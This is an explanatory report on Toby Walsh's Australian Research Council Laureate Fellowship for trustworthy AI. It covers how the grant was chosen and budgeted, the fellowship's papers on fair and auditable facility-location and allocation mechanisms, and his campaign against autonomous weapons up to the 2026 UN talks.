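# The Australian Research Council's Laureate Fellowship to Toby Walsh for Trustworthy AI

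## What did the Australian Research Council pay for, and how was the project chosen?

In July 2020 the Australian Research Council (ARC) gave Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, a five-year fellowship to study how to build AI systems that people can trust. The ARC is the government body that awards competitive grants for research outside medicine. The fellowship (grant number FL200100204) was worth $3,137,608; all dollar sums are Australian. Dan Tehan, then the education minister, announced it on 6 July along with the rest of that year's round, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Academy Fellows awarded with Australian Laureate Fellowships* (2020).

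The ARC made the award under its Australian Laureate Fellowships scheme for senior researchers. A fellow gets a supplement to a professor's salary, money to hire junior researchers, and a project budget. The scheme exists partly to attract well-known scientists to Australia or keep them there, and partly to have them train younger ones.

Walsh fitted the type. By 2020 he was Scientia Professor of Artificial Intelligence at UNSW and held a post at Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency, CSIRO. He had finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1990, and his home page lists a €2.5 million award from the European Research Council in 2016. He was well known outside the field for his campaign against autonomous weapons.

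### Five properties and two outputs

The public description of the project is four sentences long. The Australian Research Council's *2020 Laureate Profile* of Walsh gives the aim as making AI systems "fair, explainable, auditable, preserving of privacy and verifiable", but does not define these words. UNSW (2020) made them a little more concrete with three kinds of decision that people increasingly hand over to machines: who gets welfare, who is shortlisted for a job, and how to divide water rights between farmers.

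In those cases, the five words mean roughly this. A *fair* division of water gives farmers with equal claims comparable shares, though there are many definitions of "comparable" and they don't all agree. A shortlisting system is *explainable* if a rejected applicant can find out what counted against them. A welfare decision is *auditable* if an outsider can check afterwards that it followed the intended rule. *Preserving privacy* means that the agency can settle a claim without exposing the claimant's income or medical history to people who shouldn't see it. A system is *verifiable* if somebody can establish, ideally by proof and before anyone uses it, that it will behave as specified in decisions it hasn't made yet.

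The properties can also conflict. For example, an auditor wants records, but privacy is a reason to withhold them. The summary does not cover how to resolve such conflicts, which is not surprising given its length.

The "AI systems" in this project were mainly rules for sharing things out and choosing locations, although the grant's title could make a reader think first of chatbots. The research papers support this description, as does Walsh's research page, UNSW's *Scientia Professor Toby Walsh*. There he describes his background as mostly optimisation and mechanism design. A mechanism here is a fixed rule that turns what people report about their preferences into a collective decision. Walsh asks for doctoral students who want to study fairness, explainability, auditability, verification and privacy in such rules, and he names two areas, allocating resources and deciding where to put a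 facility. He adds that he has "limited expertise in machine learning" and might supervise a student on the explainability and fairness of one kind of neural network. Of UNSW's three examples, water rights is the closest to the project's main work.

Walsh does not always use the same list. His home page, *Toby Walsh*, breaks trustworthy AI down into fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy and robustness, leaving out auditing and verification. The difference probably doesn't mean much, since people in the field use such lists loosely, but the ARC's five are the better list for checking what the project delivered against what was promised.

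According to the ARC's summary, the project would produce tools for building trustworthy AI systems and policy recommendations to go with them. Including policy recommendations makes it harder to tell which of Walsh's activities the grant covered. Advice to governments on how to regulate automated decisions plainly falls within it. The ARC's profile mentions the weapons campaign in the biography, as something Walsh had already done, but not in the project summary. Walsh links the two kinds of work on his home page, where he argues that trust has social and political dimensions as well as technical ones and gives this as his reason for engaging with politicians and the public. That is a reasonable view of trust, but it doesn't show that the ARC was paying for all of this work.

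The Australian Academy of Science described the project in more commercial terms than the ARC did, writing that Walsh's work would improve the competitiveness of Australian businesses and the delivery of health services. The ARC's summary has only a general line about "significant economic and societal benefits" and does not mention health.

### How the ARC chose

Universities put candidates forward, and applications were open from 9 October to 4 December 2019. According to the Australian Research Council's *Selection Report* for the round, independent assessors submitted 486 reports, about three for each application, and candidates could respond to them. A single committee of 16 people, covering all disciplines, then ranked the applications and recommended a budget for each. The head of the ARC took that advice to the minister, who made the final decision.

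The committee worked with four weighted criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | What the committee looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator and capability | 40% | Past research, leadership, collaborations, potential for a lasting legacy |
| Project quality and innovation | 25% | An important gap in knowledge, originality, clear questions, value for money |
| Mentoring and capacity building | 25% | Record of supervising junior researchers, plans for building a team |
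| Benefit | 10% | New knowledge, and economic, social or other gains for Australia and abroad |

Add up the rows and 65% of the weight falls on the person and the group that person would build. The research plan itself counts for a quarter. Benefit, which took up much of the minister's press release, counts for a tenth. The ARC was to a large extent backing a track record, and success in the round is therefore better evidence of what assessors thought of Walsh than of what they thought of this particular plan. (The ARC report has no scores for individual candidates, so nobody outside can say how the plan did on its own.)

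The ARC considered 157 applications and approved 15, or 9.6%, down from 17 of 149 the year before. Engineering, information and computing sciences had a below-average approval rate, with 3 of 42 applications approved, while biology had 5 of 30. All 15 successful candidates had received their doctorates more than twenty years earlier.

Another approved project was close to Walsh's in subject. Robert Williamson, a machine-learning researcher at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, had won support for work on ethical machine learning but never took it up. In the ARC report, a note beside his name reads "Declined by the Administering Organisation prior to announcement", meaning that ANU turned the money down. Gracie (2020), in *ARC selects Laureate Fellows*, a trade-press account of the round, put the award at $3.1 million for a systematic theory of ethical machine learning,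 and reported that Williamson had since left ANU. Gracie wrote that Williamson declined the money himself, but the ARC's version is more authoritative, and a university can hardly administer a fellowship for someone who is leaving. Williamson moved to Germany, where he started a professorship in spring 2021, according to Cyber Valley's *Robert Williamson moves to Tübingen*.

Williamson's withdrawal explains a discrepancy in the coverage. Campus Morning Mail (2020), a higher-education newsletter, listed 15 new fellows, including Williamson, while UNSW and the Academy counted 14. The funding totals also differ, because $47.3 million was approved for 15 fellows and $44.2 million was announced for 14. The difference is about the size of Williamson's award, so the ARC does not seem to have redistributed his money to the others. His withdrawal also left Walsh's as the only announced project to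 address the trustworthiness of AI as a technical problem. Ross Buckley, also at UNSW, had a fellowship that approached data and algorithms through law and regulation.

### What the money bought

Nobody has published a breakdown of Walsh's $3,137,608 grant, but the ARC's published rules and totals for the round allow a close estimate.

Under those rules the university pays the fellow a full professor's salary. The ARC adds a supplement of $166,172 a year in 2019 dollars, a figure that includes 30% for the employer's extra costs. It may also pay for up to two postdoctoral researchers for five years each and up to two postgraduates for four years each, plus project funding of up to $300,000 a year. Dividing the round's totals for the staff items by fifteen gives an average share per fellow. If Walsh received the same, the rest of his award went to the project:

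| Item (estimate) | Basis | Five-year sum | Share of award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary supplement | $166,172 a year | $830,860 | 26% |
| Postdoctoral researchers | Two for five years, at $102,026 a year each | $1,020,260 | 33% |
| Postgraduates | Two for four years, at $27,609 a year each | $220,872 | 7% |
| Project costs | What remains | $1,065,616 | 34% |
| Total | | $3,137,608 | 100% |

This average does not seem to hide a split between fellows who had a full team and fellows who hired nobody. The round's postgraduate budget was $828,270 in each of the three middle years, which is exactly thirty times $27,609. Thirty students is two for each of the fifteen fellows, the most the rules allowed. The budgets for the first and last years are exactly 17 and 13 times the same figure, as they would be if some students started a year later than others.

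Another UNSW fellow's grant provides a second check. Dennis Del Favero, who works on digital visualisation, received $3,571,946. Subtracting the same three staff items leaves $1,499,954, which is $46 below the five-year ceiling for project funding. Such a close match would be unlikely if the staff figures were wrong, so the estimate of about $1.07 million for Walsh's project costs is probably very close to what the ARC budgeted. There is no public account of how Walsh spent the money.

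On these figures, about two-thirds of the grant was for people. The remaining third comes to about $213,000 a year, or 71% of the ceiling, which is a lot for research that needs no laboratory. It may have paid for travel, computing or more researchers.

The size of the award was typical for the scheme. The fifteen approved fellowships averaged about $3.16 million, and Walsh's was less than $18,000 below that. His was the third largest of the five at UNSW, between the chemist Martina Stenzel's $3,372,617 and the historian Alison Bashford's $2,801,473. The committee cut the successful applicants' requests, which totalled nearly $52 million, by 9%.

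The ARC awarded $3,137,608, but Walsh's home page lists the fellowship as "A$6M", nearly twice that amount, without explaining the figure. UNSW's own contribution might account for part of the difference, since the university had to pay his basic salary, but that is a guess.

### Dates and later records

Neither the ARC's profile nor UNSW's announcement gives a start date for the project, FL200100204. No public record has turned up of its start or end date, a later change to the sum awarded, or a final report, though such records may well exist.

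The closest guide to Walsh's dates is Del Favero's fellowship, from the same round and the same university. *Australian Laureate Fellowships*, an entry in a grants database of the Australian Research Data Commons, lists that project as starting in 2021 and ending in December 2025. The ARC's budget for the round covers the five financial years from 2020–21 to 2024–25. If Walsh kept to a similar calendar, his five years ended by the end of 2025, but fellows can start late, and nothing confirms that he kept to it.

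Some signs suggest that the work went on longer. UNSW advertised doctoral places on the project at $37,684 a year for three and a half years, quoting the 2024 rate. A student who started in 2024 would finish in 2027 or 2028, after the end of a five-year grant that began in 2020 or 2021. In August 2026 Walsh's home page still had a line about hiring PhD students, and his undated UNSW page describes him as "currently working on" the Laureate project. Academics' web pages are often out of date, so this is weak evidence that the grant was still running. The advertisement is better evidence that the project was still recruiting in 2024, three or four years after it began.

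The advertised stipend is also about a third higher than the $27,609 a year per student in the ARC's original budget. At the 2024 rate, the postgraduate allowance would not quite cover two students for three and a half years each. Either the ARC raised its payments with inflation or another source made up the difference.

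## What did the research find about fair and auditable decisions?

Walsh did several kinds of work during the fellowship, so a paper counts as the grant's work here only if its text names grant FL200100204. At least nine papers meet this criterion. The earliest is *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021), and the latest is from July 2026. All nine are about rules for collective decisions, such as dividing goods, electing committees or choosing a location.

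An acknowledgement shows that the grant contributed to a paper, but not how much. Five of the nine papers also acknowledge a joint American and Australian grant on "Fair Sequential Collective Decision-Making", and three acknowledge Japanese or Singaporean funders. Walsh did not co-write the July 2026 paper, *Fair Allocation of Divisible Goods under Non-Linear Valuations* by Aziz, He and colleagues (2026). *Fair Division with Indivisible Goods, Chores, and Cake* (2025) already cites that paper, so the work was under way by November 2025, and the July 2026 date doesn't show that the project was still running that month.

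Three of the papers give a good picture of the research. Walsh wrote two of them alone and one with three colleagues at UNSW.

### Rules that people can't game

All three papers study the same small problem of where to put a facility on a line when everyone wants it as close as possible. The line can be a road or a river, or it can represent the range of a thermostat or the possible deadlines for a project. A mechanism, or rule, picks a spot based on the locations people report, but people can lie about where they are.

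If three people are at 0, 0.4 and 1 on a line from 0 to 1, and the rule is to average their reported positions, the facility goes to about 0.47. The person at 0.4 can bring it to exactly 0.4 by claiming to be at 0.2. If the rule is instead to take the median, the middle report, the facility goes to 0.4 and lying doesn't help anyone. The person at 0, for example, can only move it by claiming to be to the right of 0.4, which moves it further away. The median rule is *strategy-proof*, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

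A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each person, such that nobody can gain by changing their own while everyone else sticks to theirs. Honesty in an equilibrium is safe only if other people stick to their strategies, so the guarantee is weaker than that of a strategy-proof rule, under which honesty is safe regardless of what they do.

### Replacing the coin toss

In 2012 German authorities opened criminal investigations into transplant centres across the country. Doctors had falsified how ill their patients were, and dozens of people had received organs ahead of others through Eurotransplant, a system that matches organs across several countries. Donations fell by around 30% the next year. Walsh (2023), in *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin*, starts from this scandal because of a job he took on in its aftermath. He helped to update a multinational rule for matching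 organs, and the brief explicitly required the new rule to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, so that auditors could check it. (The job came before the fellowship. His papers on organ matching date from 2017 and 2018.)

A deterministic rule would not have stopped the German doctors, because they corrupted the inputs. An auditor who reran the rule on their false records would have got the same answer. A deterministic rule would, however, prevent officials from telling a patient that they lost out in a random draw.

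Lotteries are very useful to people who design these rules, but they are hard to audit. Suppose several people each need one house from a list. No deterministic rule can be strategy-proof, treat everyone alike regardless of name, and avoid waste, meaning that no other allocation would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Drawing a random order and letting people choose in turn does all three. But an auditor can learn almost nothing about whether the draw was fair from a single result, and may need a great many results from repeated draws to be confident.

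Walsh's solution is to keep the rule deterministic and have the participants supply the randomness. The simplest version is a two-player game he calls the parity game. Each player picks 0 or 1. The "even" player wins if the numbers match, and the "odd" player wins if they differ. If the even player picked 1 more often than 0, the odd player could win more often by always picking 0, and then the even player would want to switch to 0. In the only equilibrium, both players pick 0 and 1 with equal probability, and each wins half the time.

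A modular arithmetic game works for more players. Everyone picks a whole number from 0 to *m* − 1, and the result is the remainder when the sum of these numbers is divided by *m*. For example, if *m* is 4 and everyone else's numbers add up to 5, the last player's choice of 0, 1, 2 or 3 gives a remainder of 1, 2, 3 or 0. If the last player picks each number with equal probability, each remainder is equally likely, whatever the other numbers add up to. So one player who picks uniformly at random, independently of the others, is enough to make the result uniform. If two players do this, the game is in equilibrium, because if one of them deviates, the other's choice still keeps the result uniform.

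Walsh applies the game to an older lottery called the left-right-middle rule, which puts the facility at the leftmost person with probability 1/4, at the rightmost person with probability 1/4, and halfway between them with probability 1/2. In his version, everyone submits a number from 0 to 3 along with their location, and the sum of the numbers is divided by 4. A remainder of 0 puts the facility at the leftmost person, 1 or 2 at the midpoint, and 3 at the rightmost person. For example, if the people at 0, 0.4 and 1 submit 3, 2 and 1, the sum is 6 and the remainder is 2, so the facility goes to the midpoint, 0.5. Anyone with the three locations and the three numbers can repeat this calculation by hand.

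The rule is useful because it limits the longest journey. With one person at 0 and another at 1, the best spot is the middle, where each travels 0.5. The lottery picks the middle half the time and an end half the time, so the longest journey averages 0.75, or 3/2 of the best possible. The average is never worse than 3/2 of the best, wherever people are located. No deterministic strategy-proof rule can guarantee a ratio better than 2. The median rule gives 2 here because it puts the facility at one person's location, so the other travels the whole line. Walsh's version keeps the 3/2 guarantee as long as people play the equilibrium in which they choose their numbers at random and report their locations honestly.

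That condition matters because the new rule is no longer strategy-proof. In the example, if the person at 1 learns that the others submitted 3 and 2, they can submit 2 instead of 1. The sum becomes 7, the remainder is 3, and the facility is placed at their location. Any real use would need sealed submissions, and an official who opened the envelopes early could tip off a friend, which would be insider cheating like the German doctors', though by a different method.

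The rule also depends on people being able to act randomly. Walsh cites an experiment with rock-paper-scissors in which people's choices could be as random as a computer's. This is only somewhat encouraging, because those players get many rounds against an opponent who exploits patterns, whereas someone applying for a school place picks a number once. People also have little incentive to randomise at the equilibrium, since a player's own number makes no difference to the odds if two other people are randomising. However, the rule needs only one person to choose randomly. A participant who distrusts everybody else can toss two coins at home to choose a number from 0 to 3. As long as that number stays secret until the others have committed to theirs, the others can't bias the remainder, even if they all conspire. Participants don't have this protection when an official tosses a coin.

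The paper covers six areas: voting, locating facilities, assigning tasks, school places, choosing a prizewinner from within a group, and sharing out indivisible items. Organ matching motivates the paper, but it doesn't include a mechanism specifically for that. Some of the applications look more practical than others. For example, to break ties among 1,000 applicants to a school with the basic method, each applicant would have to submit a number more than 2,500 digits long. Walsh gives a simpler method in which each student submits one or two small numbers, and the rule combines numbers from different students to fill each place in the tie-breaking order.

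In Walsh's method for awarding prizes, members of the group take turns eliminating candidates, in an order decided by the number game. Any member can change the winner whatever the others do, a property the original lottery lacked. Walsh counts this as a virtue because it gives everybody a reason to take part. It also means that one well-informed dissenter can overturn the choice of a large majority, which many groups would consider a defect. He also proves that no deterministic rule can combine this property with impartiality, which means that members have no influence over whether they themselves win.

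### Sharing the distance between groups

Walsh's paper with colleagues, *Random Rank* (Aziz, Lam and colleagues, 2022), is about fairness rather than auditing. It acknowledges partial support from the grant and names no other funder. The paper proposes a standard called Strong Proportionality for placing a facility when people are at no more than two different locations. The facility must be at the average of everyone's location, so the two groups travel the same total distance. For example, if two people are at 0 and one is at 1/3, the facility must be at 1/9. The pair travel 1/9 each, or 2/9 in total, and the third person also travels 2/9.

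This requirement is modest, since it doesn't apply when there are three or more locations. Even so, no deterministic strategy-proof rule can meet it. With one person at 0 and one at 0.5, the facility has to go to 0.25, and with people at 0 and 1, it has to go to 0.5. So the person at 0.5 can move the facility to their own location by claiming to be at 1.

Aziz and colleagues therefore require Strong Proportionality only on average over a lottery. Their rule, Random Rank, draws a number *k* from 1 to the number of people, each equally likely, and puts the facility at the *k*th highest location. In the example, the facility goes to 0 with probability 2/3 and to 1/3 with probability 1/3, so its expected location is 1/9.

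Their main theorem is that Random Rank is the only rule that achieves this while also ensuring that nobody can gain by lying about their location or swapping names with someone else, even if they know the result of the draw. The proof builds on an older theorem that every deterministic, strategy-proof rule that ignores names takes the median of the real reports and some fixed, invented ones. A lottery over such rules amounts to choosing the invented reports at random. Strong Proportionality requires all of these to be at the two ends of the line, with exact probabilities that give every rank an equal chance.

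The word "only" makes the result sound a little more impressive than it is. Drawing a person at random and placing the facility at their location gives exactly the same odds as drawing a rank. Drawing a person fails the condition about names, because someone who knew which name would come up would want to have that name, but participants who don't know the draw would notice no difference.

A more serious weakness is that Random Rank is fair only before the draw. In the example, the facility always ends up at one group's location, and the other group does all the travelling. Aziz and colleagues propose a compromise that uses the average location with probability *p* and Random Rank otherwise. When *p* is one half, the facility goes to the fair location, 1/9, half the time. As long as *p* is at most one half, people still can't improve their expected distance by lying, but someone who knew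 that the average would be used would have a reason to exaggerate.

Random Rank is also a lottery, so it has all the auditing problems that Walsh set out a year later. His number game could easily replace the random draw, with everyone submitting a number and the remainder determining the rank. But the rule would then no longer be protected against people who know the draw, since they could use their numbers to change it. For this problem, at least, the project did not find a rule that is fair in this sense, fully strategy-proof and easy to audit, and the impossibility result rules out a deterministic one.

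### Making people equally well off

Walsh (2025), in *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location*, which also acknowledges the grant, takes up a different idea of fairness. Here the aim is for everyone to be about as happy with the result as everyone else. He measures this with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If person *i* has utility *u*ᵢ and there are *n* people, the index is

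$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |u_i - u_j|}{2n \sum_i u_i}$$

It is 0 when everyone has the same utility, and it rises with inequality. A person's utility is 1 minus their distance from the facility.

Calculating the Gini index from utilities instead of distances changes which location scores as fairer. Suppose that ten people are in the middle of a line and there is one at each end. If the facility is in the middle, ten people don't have to travel at all, but the Gini index of distances is a very poor 0.83 because the other two do all the travelling. If the facility moves to one end, the index drops to 0.15, although ten people now travel half the length of the line. The Gini index of utilities is lower when the facility is in the middle, which is the better location.

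Walsh first proves that no strategy-proof rule can keep the Gini index within any fixed multiple of the best possible, and that lotteries don't help. The argument is nearly the same as the one for Strong Proportionality. With two people, the point halfway between them gives perfect equality, an index of 0. Any multiple of 0 is 0, so a rule with such a guarantee would have to pick that point every time, and people would exaggerate their positions to move it.

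He then changes the measure to 1 − *G*, the complement of the index, which is 1 under perfect equality. He does this partly to make the problem solvable, since a small error in an easy case no longer counts as an infinite failure. But the change is reasonable, because a rule that leaves people almost equal should score well.

A simple rule does well on this measure. If there are people on both sides of the middle of the line, the facility goes in the middle. If everyone is on one side, it goes where the person nearest the middle is. With two people at 0 and 1/2, the rule puts the facility at 1/2, so their utilities are 1/2 and 1, the Gini index is 1/6 and its complement is 5/6. The ideal spot is 1/4, where both have a utility of 3/4 and the complement is 1. The ratio of the ideal to the actual score is 6/5, which is the rule's worst case. With ten people, the worst case is about 1.09. Walsh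 proves that no deterministic strategy-proof rule that treats people alike and avoids waste can guarantee a ratio better than 6/5.

The median rule guarantees only 2. The left-right-middle lottery achieves 4/3 with two or three people and possibly worse with more, because half the time it puts the facility at one of the extremes. So the lottery does better than every deterministic strategy-proof rule on the longest journey, but worse than a simple deterministic one on equality. Which rule is "fair" depends on the measure, which someone has to choose before doing the mathematics.

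With two facilities, each person uses the nearer one. The standard rule puts the facilities at the leftmost and rightmost people, and its worst ratio is 35/29, about 1.21. This happens with one person at each end of the line and three in the middle, since the three travel half the line while the other two don't travel at all. Walsh's new rule, for three or more people, keeps the left facility from going further left than 1/4 and the right one from going further right than 3/4, unless everybody is on the far side of that limit. In the same five-person example, everyone now travels exactly 1/4 of the line. The worst ratio falls to 15/14, about 1.07, and no deterministic strategy-proof rule can do better than 30/29, about 1.03.

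These results are about points on a line. Walsh argues that problems in more dimensions can sometimes be split into problems on lines. His limits on what any rule can achieve also hold in two dimensions, but the performance guarantees don't automatically carry over.

### The five aims against the papers

The Australian Research Council's summary promised AI systems with five properties. The nine papers cover them very unevenly:

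| Aim | Papers found that name the grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Eight | Locations, goods and chores, committees, public budgets |
| Auditable | One | Replacing lotteries with number games |
| Verifiable | None on checking a system before use | |
| Explainable | None | |
| Preserving of privacy | None | |

The research focused mostly on fairness, and some of the other papers deal with the weakness of Random Rank in different settings. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness in Committee Voting* (2023) is about lotteries that are fair both before and after the draw. *Fair Lotteries for Participatory Budgeting* (2024) applies the same idea to residents voting on which local projects to fund. Its algorithms guarantee each voter a certain expected benefit and keep every possible result fair to groups of voters. Of the nine papers, the July 2026 one on divisible goods is closest to a problem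 like dividing water between farmers. It allows for value that doesn't grow in proportion to quantity, as when a farmer's first share of water may well save a crop while the tenth adds little.

The gaps in the table need careful interpretation. Walsh uses the word "verifiability" for the problem with lotteries, but his number games allow people to check a decision after it is made, which is auditing. All three papers prove things about a rule before anybody uses it. That could be called verification of the design, but it doesn't establish that a particular piece of software follows the rule. A rule like "put it in the middle if there are people on both sides" is easy to explain, though none of the nine papers studies explanation. The number games may even reduce privacy, since an outsider who wants to redo the sum has to see what everyone submitted.

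No paper on explanation, privacy or verification that names the grant was found, but Walsh's full list of publications may include some. The three papers contain proofs and rules that a programmer could implement in an afternoon, but they don't show whether the project also produced the software tools it was supposed to.

None of the nine papers is about language models, although chatbots became the most visible kind of AI during the grant. *Learning-Augmented Facility Location Mechanisms for Envy Ratio* (2025) comes closest to machine learning. It covers rules that help choose a facility's location by using a prediction, which could come from a trained model.

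## What has Walsh argued about autonomous weapons, and with what effect?

Walsh has campaigned publicly against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. None of the nine papers is about these weapons. The most prominent parts of his campaign, two open letters and a boycott of a Korean university, date from 2015 to 2018, so the fellowship can't have paid for them.

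### The open letters

On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, Walsh and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, announced an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". According to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI, helped organise the letter. The idea was Russell's (GBH, *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race*, 2015).

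Opposition to autonomous weapons also predated the letter. A coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had been lobbying since 2013. States had been discussing the subject in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along".

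Most of the 20,000 signatures often credited to the letter came from members of the public and well-known supporters outside AI and robotics. The Future of Life Institute (2015) counts 20,171 signatories, of whom 2,981, or about 15%, were AI and robotics researchers. That is still a lot for one discipline, and they included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

In August 2017 Walsh organised a second letter, signed by more than a hundred founders of AI and robotics companies. It asked governments to find a way of protecting people from autonomous weapons but did not use the word "ban". Formal UN talks began that November, but the letter did not cause them, because states had already agreed to the talks in December 2016. In November 2017 Walsh also organised a third letter, in which more than a hundred Australian AI researchers asked the prime minister to support negotiations on a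 ban.

### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for defence AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Korean media reported that the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous arms. Walsh and his colleagues asked the university for assurances and didn't get them. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), they promised not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its projects until the president guaranteed that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The posted letter has 57 signatories in 30 countries and territories, and none in South Korea. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning.

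Shin quickly replied that he was "saddened" and that KAIST had no intention of working on such weapons. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* quotes him as saying that the centre would develop algorithms for logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. Crowder (2018) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Walsh was not satisfied at first and said the statement left some questions unanswered. The researchers had called off the boycott by 9 April, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

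The boycott Walsh organised had the clearest effect of anything he did on the subject. Within days, the head of a major university publicly made a commitment that he had not made when asked privately. The effect on the centre's work is much less clear. If Shin was telling the truth about its plans, there was nothing for the boycott to stop. The centre stayed open, and the terms for ending the boycott did not include outside inspection. "Unmanned navigation" is also useful for weapons, whatever its developers intend.

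In 2022, during the fellowship, Russia indefinitely barred Walsh and 120 other Australians from entering the country, accusing them of a "Russophobic agenda". Russia probably included Walsh because he had criticised its military's use of AI. But the list also included many journalists and business people, so his inclusion is weak evidence of how seriously Russia took his campaign.

### The case for a ban and the objections to it

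Under the laws of war, soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Walsh argues that machines can't reliably make these judgements. A man with a rifle, for example, may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier trying to surrender.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, makes the best-known objection, that human soldiers are bad at this too. They get frightened and angry, and shoot early because they want to live. A robot that doesn't need to protect itself could wait until it was sure. Arkin doesn't claim that existing machines are good enough, and he has supported a moratorium until they are.

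Russell, Tegmark and Walsh answered this argument in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in August 2015. They wrote that if the trained soldiers of law-abiding countries break the rules so often that robots would do better, it is strange to expect dictators and terrorists to use only robots that follow the rules. This is a good reply to anyone who uses Arkin's point to oppose a ban, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about what the machines could do. AI has improved enormously since 2015, and each year's progress weakens arguments based on what machines can't do, but not arguments about who will own them.

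Several governments, including those of the United States and Russia, have argued that existing law is enough. Under that law, an army may not use a weapon that it can't direct at a lawful target, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires the states that have joined it to review new weapons for legality. Supporters of a treaty reply that each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and that existing law doesn't specify how much control a human must keep. Terrorists, who are one of Walsh's concerns, would ignore a new treaty as readily as the old ones. A treaty could affect them only by keeping arms companies from mass-producing weapons that later reach the black market.

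Walsh and other campaigners also argue that nobody would clearly be accountable for an unlawful killing by a machine. The programmer didn't choose the victim, and the commander may not have been able to foresee the choice. The usual objection is that a commander is responsible for the decision to deploy any weapon, including one that behaves unpredictably. This objection is convincing when the commander was reckless, but less so when a tested system fails in a way nobody expected, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The state might still owe compensation, but no individual would be guilty. Accidents with ordinary weapons can have the same result, so this is more a reason for strict rules on deployment than for a ban on the whole category.

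The letters depend more on Walsh's other two arguments, about scale and an arms race. In the KAIST letter, he and his co-signers warned that autonomous weapons would let armies fight faster and at a greater scale than ever before, and that despots could turn them on civilians. Massacres have so far needed many participants, and some people refuse to take part. Walsh has argued that one programmer could do what used to take an army. Cheap remote-controlled drones are already a danger, but each needs an operator's attention, so the number of operators limits the number of attacks. Autonomy removes that limit. Arkin's objection doesn't refute this argument either, because a machine that was excellent at telling people apart could use that ability to hunt a particular group.

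The 2015 signatories were mainly concerned about an arms race. They predicted that if any major military power pressed ahead, others would follow, and that the weapons would become as common as Kalashnikovs because they need no rare materials. One objection is that a country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't, and that nobody could check whether its rivals were keeping to a ban. Autonomy is largely a matter of software, so a drone that needs a pilot's approval for each strike could attack without it hours later, after an update, and an inspector looking at the drone would see no difference. Walsh replies that a ban can do a lot of good without being watertight, and he points to earlier bans as evidence.

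### Chemical weapons and blinding lasers

In 2015 the signatories pointed to the treaties on chemical weapons and blinding lasers, among others. In 2018 Walsh and his colleagues mentioned only the lasers and wrote that "we can simply decide not to develop them".

The laser ban is a 1995 protocol to the same convention under which states are now discussing autonomous weapons. States agreed to it before any army had used such lasers widely, and they have generally complied with it even though it has no inspectors. So the comparison does show that a ban can succeed without verification. However, the protocol covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, and leaves armies free to use lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Armies lost little by giving up the banned kind, but they would lose more by giving up autonomous weapons.

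Chemical weapons are a better match in one respect, because armies had used them on a large scale before the bans. States prohibited their use in 1925 but not their possession until the 1990s, in a convention with declared stockpiles and an inspectorate. Syria later used them anyway. That history suggests that a ban can be worth having even if it comes late and some governments break it. But inspectors can look for chemicals and factories, and there is no obvious way to inspect for the software that makes a weapon autonomous.

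Autonomous weapons therefore combine the difficulties of both cases. They are militarily valuable, as chemical weapons once seemed to be, and a ban on them would be at least as hard to verify as the one on lasers. It is also too late to prevent their development, so any treaty would have to restrict weapons that armies already have. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, describes growing alarm over their use in conflicts including those in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

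### Where the UN talks stand

Another objection, that nobody has agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, is weaker than it used to be. In 2023 states told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group's report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by its human operator. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, had called the draft description "workable and principled".

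Legal scholar Aurel Sari is less satisfied in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, as a launcher is with a missile. The final text requires only that they operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and a third system may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari argues that a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could feed into such an attack. Governments may therefore have agreed on the wording without agreeing on what it covers.

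The treaty's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to Farge, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and every decision needed consensus. After arguing through the night over a few words, the parties agreed to develop an instrument over the next two years and left open whether it would be binding. The mandate uses "elaborate" because some had objected to "negotiate", as the conference president, Julien Thoni, explained in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

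The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed this as a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down. The mandate is real progress after more than a decade of talks, but not quite towards what Walsh asked for in 2015. Thoni described the task as working out which weapons existing humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. That is closer to the position of governments that think existing law is enough than to Walsh's.

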